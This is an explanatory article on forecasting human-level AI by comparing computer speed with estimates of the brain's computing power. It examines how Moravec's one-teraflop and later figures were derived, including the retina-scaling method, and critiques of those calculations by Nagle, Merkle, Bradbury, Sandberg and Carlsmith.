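# One teraflop, one human brain: hardware-equivalence arguments for human-level AI

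## The claim and the units it uses

A hardware-equivalence argument is a method of forecasting when machines will match human intelligence. The forecaster estimates how much computing the human brain does, works out when computers that powerful will be affordable, and expects human-level artificial intelligence (AI) at about that time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the argument from the 1970s onwards, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later became its other well-known advocate. Forecasters of AI progress still use estimates of the brain's computing power, but they now use them differently.

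The boldest version of the claim is that the human brain does about as much computing as a machine running at one teraflop, or one trillion arithmetic operations per second, and that human-level AI will arrive at about the same time as affordable computers of that speed.

Behind the claim stands an argument in three steps:

1. The brain performs the equivalent of N operations per second.
2. Affordable computers reach N operations per second in year Y.
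3. Human-level AI follows at about Y.

Each of the three steps can fail while the other two hold. The first fails if N, the brain figure, is wrong. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), the cost of computing falls tenfold every five years, so a brain figure a thousand times too low puts Y fifteen years too early. The second step fails if the hardware trend slows, and it isn't enough if the machines exist but nobody uses them for AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected the largest supercomputers to go on serving physicists, because a machine costing tens of millions of dollars is a poor substitute for a person.

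John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, objected to the third step almost at once. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence, even on machines a billion times more powerful. He also thought the computers of 1976 might be enough if programmed well. If McCarthy was right on either point, Y would be of little use in predicting when human-level AI arrives, even if N were exact and the hardware trend perfectly steady.

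If N is one teraflop, the second step had come true by 2009, when J. Storrs Hall reported for the Foresight Institute that graphics processors delivered a couple of teraflops for roughly $500. Human-level AI did not follow around then, so the first step, the third step, or both are wrong in the one-teraflop version.

### Operations, instructions and bits

A computer stores a floating-point number as significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The amount and the rate are easy to confuse because older texts write "FLOPS" for the rate, and "teraflop" has come to mean 10^12 FLOP/s even though the word omits "per second". A one-teraflop machine that runs for a day completes about 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP.

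Moravec usually counted instructions instead of floating-point operations. An instruction is a single command to a processor, such as to fetch a number from memory, compare two numbers, or jump to another part of the program. MIPS stands for million instructions per second, so one million MIPS is 10^12 instructions per second. This differs from one teraflop because an instruction need not involve any floating-point arithmetic. One floating-point operation could take several instructions on an early computer, while later processors can complete several such operations in one clock cycle.

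Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compared MIPS with FLOP/s in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation (running a model of a particular brain, copied from a scan, on a computer). Across the computers in their data, FLOP/s grew roughly as MIPS to the power 0.89, so faster machines tended to have fewer FLOP/s per MIPS. The ratio also varied between machines by a factor of at least a hundred. Special-purpose hardware complicates the conversion further. Moravec rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when it played chess but only a thousand MIPS as a general-purpose computer.

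*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) measures computing power in bits per second, a unit borrowed from information theory. If a device can move into any of S equally likely states in a time t, its computing power is log2(S)/t bits per second. A device whose next state is fully predictable therefore has zero computing power, however fast it runs. By this measure the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories in the 1970s, had a computing power of about 10^7 bits per second. It executed about a million instructions per second, so one instruction was equivalent to about ten bits.

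Other writers converted bits to operations at different rates, which changed the result. Nagle (1990), in *Building a brain, revisited*, took a brain figure of 10^14 bits per second from Moravec's book *Mind Children*, assumed 64 bits per floating-point operation, and arrived at 1.6 teraflops. At ten bits per instruction, the same brain figure gives 10^13 instructions per second, which Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, also gives for his mid-1980s calculation. The two results differ sixfold because of the conversion rate alone.

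Some authors rejected computer units. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, thought that neither MIPS nor megaflops (millions of FLOP/s) suited the brain and proposed counting operations at its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. This count stays close to the biology, but it leaves open how many floating-point operations a computer needs to reproduce one synaptic event. That number depends on how much of the chemistry the computer has to reproduce.

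*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. Carlsmith states explicitly that these estimates do not assume that the brain works like a processor. A brain figure in any unit likewise does not imply that neurons do arithmetic. A person working through a calculation step by step is very slow by comparison. Moravec put human general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second.

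FLOP/s also don't measure much of what a computer needs, most importantly memory, but also fast connections between memory and processor. Carlsmith assumes that these are adequate, so his figures alone cannot show that a particular machine is good enough.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain figures depend on a few biological quantities. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which are nerve cells that receive signals from other cells and send out their own. Earlier writers had only rougher estimates. Moravec used 40 billion in the 1970s and 100 billion in 1998, while Merkle took a range of 10 billion to a trillion from a textbook.

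A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. Estimates of the number of synapses in the whole brain generally range from about 10^14, which Moravec used in 1998, to about 10^15, which appears in both Merkle's article and the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap. That is between one thousand and twelve thousand synapses per neuron.

Neurons signal by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a neuron's outgoing fibre to its synapses. A neuron can fire up to about 1,000 times per second but rarely does. Merkle assumed an average of 10 spikes per second, and Bostrom used 100 in a 1998 estimate. Lower averages now look more likely. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* puts the total across all synapses at 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 signals per second. That averages about 0.18 to 6.4 signals per second at each synapse if the brain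 has 10^14 synapses, and a tenth of that if it has 10^15.

The neuron count is the smallest source of uncertainty in estimates of the brain's computing power. Using 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion hardly changes an estimate, whereas using a realistic average firing rate instead of the maximum changes it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It is also unknown how much computation each spike requires, and counting neurons cannot determine this.

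### What the proponents claimed

One teraflop is at the low end of the optimistic estimates. By his own account, Moravec first arrived at a rough figure of 10^12 operations per second in the early 1970s, when AI laboratories had machines a million times slower and colleagues found the number "horribly pessimistic". Nagle stated a figure of 1.6 teraflops outright in 1990. Merkle's 1989 article gives 10^12 only as the bottom of a range that reaches 10^14, and he thought other methods pointed higher still.

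Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix of published estimates contains only one other entry near a teraflop, an undated figure of 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second under the name Seitz. But the inputs listed beside it (50 billion neurons, 20,000 synapses per neuron and 40 firings per second) multiply to 4 × 10^16. The calculation may have omitted the synapses, since 50 billion neurons times 40 firings per second is exactly 2 × 10^12.

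A few people thought less computing power was enough. Hall assigned a figure of 10^11 operations per second, then the speed of a top-end personal computer, to Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research. Hall chose the number himself to represent Minsky's insistence that existing computers were already adequate.

Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and to 10^14 in the 1990s. In a paper submitted in December 1997, he wrote that the biggest supercomputers could do a trillion calculations per second and were "within a factor of a hundred" of the power to mimic a human mind. The argument's best-known proponent therefore judged existing teraflop computers not powerful enough. He expected cheap machines to have sufficient hardware in the 2020s. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an article of December 2000, he called his brain figure "a risky extrapolation"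 that would have to serve until something better came along.

These writers accepted that a fast enough computer would not think without further work. Moravec wrote in 1978 that the machine "must be properly programmed" and that how long this would take was controversial. Merkle called software a major challenge, and Nagle conceded that nobody knew how to make his proposed machine intelligent. But Moravec believed that programming would turn out easier than his critics guessed once the hardware was there. The third step of the argument depends on that belief, which an estimate of the brain's computing power cannot establish.

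The figures also estimate two different things. Moravec's 10^14 is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons, and he doubted that it would be enough to simulate each neuron individually. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take 10^18 FLOP/s with a network of spiking neurons and 10^22 with a model of the electrical behaviour inside each cell. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives a much wider range, from 10^12 to 10^28. That range includes both kinds of estimate, and AI Impacts warns that some of the figures do not look credible to it.

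The table below gives the main brain figures up to 10^20. The figures for Kurzweil, Bostrom and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas come from Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix. The figure for Eric Drexler, also a nanotechnology researcher, comes from AI Impacts. Because the units differ, a gap of less than a factor of ten between two rows means little.

| Year | Author | Brain figure | Unit (per second) |
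|---|---|---|---|
| early 1970s | Moravec | 10^12 | operations |
| 1976 | Moravec | 4 × 10^13 | bits |
| mid-1980s | Moravec | 10^13 | operations |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10^12 to 10^16, depending on method | operations |
| 1990 | Nagle | 1.6 × 10^12 | FLOP |
| 1996 | Freitas | 10^14 | bits |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10^14 | instructions |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10^17 | operations |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | calculations |
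| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking-network emulation | 10^18 | FLOP |
| 2019 | Drexler | under 10^15 | FLOP |
| 2020 | Carlsmith, range he finds plausible | 10^13 to 10^17 | FLOP |
| 2020 | Carlsmith, from neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 | FLOP |

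## The origin of the one-teraflop figure

Moravec's figure came out of his work on robot vision. At Stanford in the 1970s, he was programming a vehicle to steer around obstacles with a television camera. According to *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), the program needed several minutes of computing for each frame, so testing a single change could take hours. He blamed the hardware and tried to work out how much faster a computer would have to be to match a nervous system. He later recalled first writing up an estimate in 1974, after comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, from May 1976, contains the full calculation.

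### Information per second

Moravec wanted a measure that would apply equally to a brain and a machine. He started from the observation that things which compute a lot change state in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a rock just stays as it is. Information theory already had a formula for how unexpected a change is. If a system can move from its present state to any of N next states, and the i-th of these has probability p_i, the information in the move is

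−Σ p_i log2(p_i) bits.

Moravec called this quantity compute energy. To get compute power, he divided each term of the sum by the expected time of that transition, which gives bits per second. A fair coin tossed once a second has a compute power of one bit per second. At the same rate, a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only 0.08 bits per second, because its outcome is easy to predict.

For N equally likely outcomes that each take time t, this reduces to the simple version given earlier, log2(N)/t. No other set of probabilities gives a higher value for N outcomes, so this is an upper bound when the probabilities are unknown. Moravec used this bound for both the computer and the brain. The combined compute power of two independent machines is the sum of their separate powers, so he could work out a value for one neuron and multiply.

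Moravec accepted that how unexpected a change is depends on the observer. A display that counts 1, 2, 3 has no compute power for an adult who knows what comes next, but it may have some for a small child. A computer is just as predictable as the display to anyone who knows its program and data. To get a compute power above zero, Moravec had to treat the program as unknown and count everything the machine might be told to do.

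### A million PDP-10s

A PDP-10 instruction combined one of 2^5 commands, one of 2^4 accumulators (fast stores for the numbers in use) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possible instructions, or 27 bits per instruction. The machine executed one instruction every microsecond, so its compute power was at most 27 million bits per second.

Moravec thought the true value was lower, because many different sequences of instructions leave the machine in the same state. Swapping two instructions, for example, often changes nothing. He took the extreme case in which order never matters. The million instructions executed in one second can come in one million factorial (1,000,000!) orders, and log2 of that number is 18.5 million bits. Subtracting this from 27 million leaves 8.5 million bits per second. Disks could add a little, and he rounded the total up to 10 million.

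For the brain, Moravec admitted that his assumptions were "not unassailable". He assumed that the computing happens in the neurons and their connections, not in nucleic acids or other chemicals, and that the brain uses its neurons reasonably efficiently. He also assumed that a neuron is either firing or not firing and can change about once per millisecond, and that there are 40 billion neurons. Each neuron then contributes one bit per millisecond, so the compute power of the brain is

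40 × 10^9 bits / 10^-3 seconds = 40 × 10^12 bits per second.

Moravec called this about a million times the maximum power of a PDP-10. The ratio is 1.5 million if the PDP-10's maximum power is 27 million bits per second, and 4.7 million if it is 8.5 million. A PDP-10 executed a million instructions per second, so a million of them would execute a trillion, which is the one-teraflop figure. Without the rounding, the same calculation gives 1.5 to 4.7 trillion instructions per second.

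Moravec also ranked animals on this scale. He rated a slug with a thousand neurons at about a million bits per second and a bee with a million neurons at about a billion, which puts a PDP-10 between the two. A sperm whale ranks above a human. Because the scale assigns every neuron the same number of bits per second, it ranks animals only by neuron count and indicates little about how well they use their neurons.

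Moravec also treated the computer and the brain differently. He lowered his estimate of the computer's power because different sequences of instructions can lead to the same result, but he did not lower his estimate of the brain's power for different patterns of firing that lead to the same behaviour. He also considered all the ways evolution could have wired the neurons, while treating the computer's circuits as fixed.

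Moravec was aware of the second difference and worked out how much it mattered. If an engineer could rewire a processor for every new task, 100,000 components that each switch in 100 nanoseconds would have a compute power of 10^12 bits per second, and the brain would be only forty times as powerful. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec put the advantage of raw circuitry over the finished computer at about a thousandfold, which would make the brain about 4,000 times as powerful. He kept the circuits fixed because writing a program is much quicker than designing a circuit. That is a good reason when planning a research project, but it means that part of the factor of a million comes from using a general-purpose computer rather than from the brain.

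### The check from vision

Moravec also derived the factor of a million in a second way. The first layers of the visual system apply simple operations to an image, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings from each point. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the image as a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation. If the cortex does as much computing for its size as the retina, it can perform a thousand such operations on each image. At ten images per second, that makes 10,000 operations per second, each on a million pixels.

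On a PDP-10, one such operation took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, even in carefully hand-written code, and would have taken 160 seconds for a million pixels. The human visual system was therefore 1.6 million times faster. Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, a saving he simply assumed to be a factor of ten. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy called for a larger allowance. He also noted that, on Moravec's numbers, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, so a slow demonstration should already have been possible.

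The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so 100,000 PDP-10s for vision become a million for the whole brain. In the 1978 restatement, Moravec took this as agreement between his two calculations. But the agreement depends on the old tenfold allowance, which the restatement no longer states. Moravec converts 10,000 operations per second into 3 million per hour, when the correct number is 36 million. He either kept the allowance without mentioning it or made a mistake. At his rate of 30 operations per hour for a typical computer, the correct number gives 1.2 million computers for vision and 12 million for the whole brain. Without the allowance, the calculation from vision therefore gives 12 trillion instructions per second, or about ten teraflops rather than one.

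The restatement also has a simpler version of the main argument for general readers. In this version, a computer performs a million simple steps per second, while the brain's 40 billion neurons can each switch a thousand times per second. Taken at face value, these numbers make the brain 40 million times as powerful as the computer, yet Moravec again concludes that the ratio is a million. His ratio requires each computer instruction to count as about forty neural switchings. The original calculation makes this conversion using the number of bits per instruction, which the simple version omits. Counting one operation per switching would give a brain figure of 40 trillion operations per second.

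### Nagle's machine

Nagle used the brain figure from Moravec's *Mind Children* to specify and price a machine. On 9 January 1990, he posted a proposal to the online discussion group comp.ai to build a brain from a processor that Motorola had announced the week before. The chip had more than 4 million transistors and delivered 200 megaflops. He calculated that processing 10^14 bits per second, at 64 bits per floating-point operation, would take about 8,000 of these chips.

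Nagle copied the layout used by the computer maker Ncube, with 64 processors on a board and 16 boards in a cabinet. Eight cabinets would hold 8,192 processors with a total speed of 1.6 teraflops, in a row about 25 feet long. He allowed $1,000 for each processor, $500 for a support chip and $500 for 4 megabytes of memory. He doubled the cost of the parts to get the price of the whole system, about $32 million, which was what the largest supercomputers cost at the time. Nagle conceded that nobody knew how to program the machine, but wrote that "it could be built today."

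Nagle's post wrongly gives the total memory as 2 terabytes; 8,192 processors with 4 megabytes each have about 32 gigabytes. He correctly put a quarter of a gigabyte on each board, but gave each cabinet of 16 boards 250 gigabytes instead of 4. This error doesn't affect the 1.6-teraflop figure, which depends only on the brain figure and the divisor of 64.

The divisor of 64 bits is harder to defend. It is the length of the number that a floating-point operation produces, but Moravec's 1976 measure is based on uncertainty about which instruction the machine will execute next, regardless of the length of the result. The PDP-10 worked with 36-bit words, but Moravec credited each instruction with at most 27 bits, and with 8.5 after the discount for order. At 8.5 bits per instruction, 10^14 bits per second is about 12 trillion instructions per second.

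Moravec's account of the later figure also suggests that Nagle's divisor is wrong. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gives the brain figure from *Mind Children* as ten trillion arithmetic operations per second, so his habit of counting instructions can't explain the difference from Nagle's result. He also recalled reaching the ten trillion by scaling up a count of operations for the retina. If so, he started with operations, and the bits have to be converted back at the same rate of ten bits per operation. Nagle divided by 64 instead, which cut the estimate by more than four fifths.

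The table shows how the result changes with the divisor. The figures in the last column are simple arithmetic from 10^14 bits per second.

| Bits per operation | Origin of the divisor | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Moravec's PDP-10, after the discount for order | 11.8 |
| 10 | Moravec's two versions of his *Mind Children* figure | 10 |
| 27 | Moravec's PDP-10, before the discount | 3.7 |
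| 64 | Nagle's floating-point operation | 1.6 |

To reach ten trillion operations per second, Nagle would have needed 50,000 of the Motorola chips, and by his own cost assumptions, the machine would have cost $200 million.

There is something to be said for Nagle, because Moravec's measure did not stay the same. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, an economist's study of computer performance since the nineteenth century, used a later version in which the information per operation is

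6 + log2(memory) + word length.

In this version, the length of the numbers counts. A PDP-10 would have about 65 bits per operation (6 for the constant, 23 for its 9.4 million bits of memory and 36 for its word length), and 64 would be a reasonable divisor for a machine of 1990. But the same change would reduce the 1976 brain figure from 1.5–4.7 trillion instructions per second to about 0.6 trillion. If one instruction on the same computer can be worth either 8.5 bits or 65, converting a brain figure from bits per second into operations is uncertain by at least a factor of about eight.

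Nordhaus liked the measure because the data it needs are available for virtually every computer since 1940. He also noted that it leaves out many important operations of modern computers and ignores improvements in software. For modern machines, he preferred tests on actual tasks. No such test existed for comparing a computer with a whole brain, which is presumably why Moravec needed such an abstract measure.

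### Bradbury's count

Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Blue Gene*, reached a figure of about a trillion operations per second without using bits. He was replying on a mailing list to someone who had pointed out that Blue Gene, a planned IBM supercomputer, would perform 10^15 operations per second, still a hundred times short of a common estimate for the brain. Bradbury answered that Moravec's figure was only 10^14, and that counting only the neocortex would lower it further, since the neocortex is largely what makes humans more intelligent than other animals. He assumed that it has 20 billion neurons, each firing 10 to 100 times per second. The product is 2 × 10^11 to 2 × 10^12, which he rounded to between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per second.

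The calculation is easy to follow, and its firing rates are more realistic than Moravec's thousand per second. But Bradbury counts a spike as one operation, no matter how many synapses it reaches. Merkle, in *Brain limits*, counts an operation at every synapse and gets about 10^16 per second, at least ten thousand times Bradbury's figure. Bradbury also leaves out about three quarters of the brain's neurons, including those that control movement and keep the body running. That may be fair for a machine that only has to reason, but Moravec wanted robots that could see and move.

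Bradbury thought his low figure began to explain why computers capable of far fewer than a billion operations per second could recognise speech. This is weak support for the figure, because recognising speech is only a small part of what the neocortex does. The whole neocortex could require much more computation even if a small computer can recognise speech.

Bradbury's result is close to Moravec's but doesn't confirm it. Moravec assumed twice as many neurons, switching at 10 to 100 times the rate, which gave 40 trillion switchings per second. He then reduced this to a trillion by counting one computer instruction as equivalent to many switchings. Bradbury made no such conversion, and would have got 20 trillion with Moravec's rate of a thousand switchings per second for each neuron.

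### The neuron as a switch

Moravec and Bradbury both treat the neuron as a switch that is either on or off. Nagle's estimate comes from *Mind Children*, whose figure started from the retina instead. If a switch is a bad model of a neuron, two of the three derivations of the one-teraflop figure lose their basis.

Moravec's figure was too high in one respect, because he assumed that every neuron was equally likely to be on or off in each millisecond, which would mean about 500 firings per second. At the 10 spikes per second that Merkle assumed, a neuron fires in only one millisecond out of a hundred, so its state is more predictable and carries less information. Moravec's general formula then gives about 80 bits per second for each neuron instead of 1,000, and 3.2 × 10^12 bits per second for the brain. At 8.5 to 27 bits per instruction, the brain's equivalent is only 0.1 to 0.4 trillion instructions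 per second. Moravec could reply that he was measuring what neurons can do, not what they usually do, and that he had rated the PDP-10 at its maximum too.

The more serious problem, which makes the figure too low, is that it counts each neuron's switching but not the computation that determines it. Whether a neuron fires depends on the signals that reach it through thousands of synapses, and a program that simulates the neuron has to combine those signals before it can set the switch. One trillion operations per second is about 12 per second for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or one every 100 seconds for each of its 10^14 synapses. Even if a neuron's output is just on or off, 12 operations per second are far too few to compute it from thousands of inputs.

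Moravec's later figure of 10^14 instructions per second allows each of 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions per second, about eighty times as many as one teraflop does. Even so, Moravec (1998) doubted in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that it was enough to simulate single neurons, because an actual neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. A switch that changes once per millisecond can't represent exactly when within the millisecond a pulse occurs.

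A trillion operations per second may still be enough for human-level intelligence, since a program may be able to imitate whole groups of neurons with less computation than simulating each neuron would take, as Moravec expected. The human genome contains only a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so he concluded that much of the brain consists of regular structures that learning later adapts. A program might exploit that regularity to reduce the computation it needs.

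But counting switches can't show how much it would save, because that depends on programs and brain tissue. Estimating the saving requires comparing a piece of the nervous system whose function is well understood with a program that does the same thing. By the mid-1980s, when he redid his calculation for *Mind Children*, Moravec had stopped counting switches and was using the retina for this comparison.

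## Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball, where the lens projects an image. It is part of the brain, but it lies at the edge of the nervous system, so researchers can study it even in living animals. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, part of chapter 3 of his book *Robot*, gives it about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells respond to the image and pass signals to wide-spreading horizontal cells and narrower bipolar cells. Amacrine cells add cross-connections, and ganglion cells collect the resulting signals. The outgoing fibres of a million ganglion cells form the optic nerve.

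The retina's 100 million cells share a million outgoing fibres, too few to send the rest of the brain a copy of the image. Each fibre signals differences in brightness within one small patch. A ganglion cell may respond when the centre of its patch is brighter than the surroundings, which helps to locate edges, or when the brightness changes over time, which indicates motion.

Like the retina, robot vision programs look for edges and motion, and Moravec had spent years writing them. The retina was the only part of the brain for which he both thought he knew the function and had a program that did roughly the same job. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called it "a kind of Rosetta stone" for converting nervous tissue into computation.

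### The derivation

Moravec set out the calculation in 1998. The retina makes a million detections at a time, a program needs about 100 instructions for each, and the retina processes about ten images per second:

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina, the whole brain does the equivalent of 10^14 instructions per second.

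The million detections correspond to the fibres of the optic nerve, whose number is well established. The figure of 100 instructions comes from Moravec's experience with robot vision and fits his 1976 PDP-10 timings, which imply about 150 instructions or more per pixel. In 2000, Moravec estimated "a few hundred" instructions but still put the retina at just over 1,000 MIPS. At 300 instructions, the retina would need 3,000 MIPS and the brain 3 × 10^14 instructions per second.

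The rate of ten images per second is less certain. According to Carlsmith, Moravec chose it in *Mind Children* because people can't distinguish separate frames shown any faster. But Moravec acknowledged in the same passage that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. The retina must pass on some information at that speed, and a program that did the same would have to run five times as often.

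Merkle assumed an even higher rate in his 1989 article. He allowed 100 additions for each comparison between the centre of a patch and its surroundings, repeated 100 times per second, citing a private communication from Tom Binford, a computer vision researcher. For the retina's million fibres, this comes to 10^10 additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure. Merkle then compared the retina's 10^8 nerve cells with the brain's 10^10 to 10^12. The brain is 100 to 10,000 times larger by this count, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

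Merkle thought this agreed well with Moravec's figure at the time, 10^13. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, Merkle's method gives 8.6 × 10^12, which is even closer. But the two results agree only because differences in the calculations cancel. Merkle's estimate of the retina's speed is ten times Moravec's, while his ratio of brain to retina, with the modern count, is less than a tenth of Moravec's. Merkle also cited *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for comments, so his result is not an independent check.

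Experience with robots suggests that 10^9 instructions per second (1,000 MIPS) is at least a reasonable figure for detecting edges and motion. By 1998, Moravec could cite several programs, including his own, that needed about that much computing power to build a coarse three-dimensional map of a robot's surroundings from stereo cameras. Mapping is harder than finding edges, although these programs worked at only moderate resolution.

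### Neurons or volume

The step from the retina to the whole brain is much less secure. The brain has 86 billion neurons and the retina about 100 million, a ratio of 860. Multiplying Moravec's 10^9 operations per second for the retina by 860 gives 8.6 × 10^11, or about one teraflop if an instruction counts as a floating-point operation. This is the boldest figure for the brain. Changing only the scaling rule, to a volume ratio of 75,000 to 100,000, gives about a hundred teraflops, the figure Moravec defended in 1998.

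The two rules assign different amounts of computation to each brain neuron. Moravec's estimate for the retina works out to ten instructions per second per neuron. Scaling by neuron count applies that same figure to the rest of the brain. Scaling by volume gives about 1,000, because the brain has about a hundred times as much tissue per neuron as the retina.

In his 2004 account, Moravec recalled scaling by neuron count in the mid-1980s and switching to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He gave a fuller reason in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), a series of exchanges published with his article in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. One large neuron takes about as much material and energy as two neurons of half the size, so evolution should favour whatever arrangement does the most computing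 for its volume, regardless of the number of cells. He suggested that a neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, supports Moravec on this point. Carlsmith cites an estimate that it contains about 50 billion granule cells, each with comparatively few synapses. That is more than half of the brain's neurons in about a tenth of its weight. If every neuron did the same amount of computing, the cerebellum would do most of the brain's computing. This is hard to believe, because the cortex makes up about 80% of the brain's weight and has far more synapses per neuron.

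Volume is also an imperfect measure. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* objects that much of the brain consists of bundles of wiring, while the retina does not. Long fibres take up space without adding much computation, so the brain should do less computing for its size than the retina. The article reduces Moravec's figure by up to a factor of ten for this and other differences, which gives 10 to 100 trillion operations per second. It presents the factor as a guess.

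The size of the retina is also a problem. In 1998, Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. That is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times that size. His ratio of 100,000 would require a retina of only 0.015 cubic centimetres. In a later article for *Scientific American*, which the Foresight Institute quotes, he gave the weight of the retina's processing circuitry as 0.02 grams and the ratio as 75,000. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer of low-power electronics whose 2010 figures Carlsmith reports, estimated the volume of the whole retina at 0.4 cubic centimetres. The brain is less than 4,000 times as large as that, so the same 10^9 operations per second scale to only about four teraflops.

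Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each author counted. Moravec weighed the processing circuitry, apparently without the light-sensitive cells, while Sarpeshkar measured the whole retina. The usual count of 100 million neurons includes the light-sensitive cells, which make up most of the total, so comparing it with Moravec's volume exaggerates the difference between scaling by neuron count and scaling by volume. For the whole retina, neuron count gives 0.9 teraflops and volume gives about four. For the processing circuitry alone, which has tens of millions of neurons at most, neuron count gives up to about nine teraflops and volume gives 75. The two methods therefore differ by a factor of four to ten or somewhat more, instead of a hundred.

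The same ambiguity may explain why *Mind Children* gave ten trillion operations per second rather than one trillion. To get from 10^9 to 10^13, Moravec must have multiplied by 10,000. A brain of 100 billion neurons has 10,000 times as many as a retina of ten million, which is roughly the retina's count without its light-sensitive cells. With those cells included, the retina has 100 million neurons and the ratio is only 1,000.

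The figure of 10,000 may also have been a compromise, since it lies midway, in orders of magnitude, between a neuron ratio of 1,000 and a volume ratio of 100,000. This explanation seems more likely because *Mind Children*, as quoted by Carlsmith, describes the retina's neurons as "smaller and more tightly packed than average". Moravec therefore knew about the problem with counting neurons by 1988, and his later recollection that he simply scaled by neuron count may leave out an adjustment.

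Carlsmith also lists ratios for energy use and synapses, both from Sarpeshkar's figures for the retina. The table shows the result of applying each ratio to Moravec's 10^9 operations per second.

| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, all retinal cells | 860 | 0.86 |
| Neurons, without light-sensitive cells | up to about 10,000 | up to about 10 |
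| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 |
| Volume, Sarpeshkar's whole retina | 4,000 | 4 |
| Volume or weight, Moravec's retina | 75,000 to 100,000 | 75 to 100 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 100 to 1,000 |

If most of the brain's computing happens at synapses, the last row is the most relevant, and it supports Moravec's higher figure or an even higher one. But that row depends on an estimate of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith could not find out where Sarpeshkar got that number.

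### Sandberg's objections

In the 1998 commentary, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the brain. He described it as highly optimised and fairly stereotyped, meaning that the same circuit repeats across it with little variation. The retina also has to be flat to receive an image, which lengthens the distances between its cells. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might have much more computing power for its size. Sandberg therefore rejected scaling by volume and preferred scaling by the number of neurons.

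Sandberg then drew the wrong conclusion from his preferred method. He put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina at 10^8, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, and concluded that Moravec's 10^8 MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by these ratios gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure 10 to 100 times too large. Moravec did not mention the error in his reply. Sandberg did have another reason to expect a higher figure, because his separate estimate from the connections between groups of cortical neurons was 10^10 MIPS.

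Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use some other structure if he had a convincing program to compare with it. He thought the 10^14 estimate could be too high, because vision is so important to survival, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average brain tissue. But he thought the estimate could also be too low, since evolution may have found better designs in the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be transparent.

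This reply is fair, but Moravec had no evidence about which effect was larger, and the retina calculation doesn't limit the size of either. His whole extrapolation depends on an impression he described in *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000), where he wrote that most of the brain "remains mysterious" but that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

Carlsmith adds that the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and that its circuits have fewer connections and less feedback. The difference in learning seems the most important, because a program that adjusts itself has to do work that a fixed edge detector doesn't. Still, it is not obvious that each difference means more computation per neuron or per gram, and several retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

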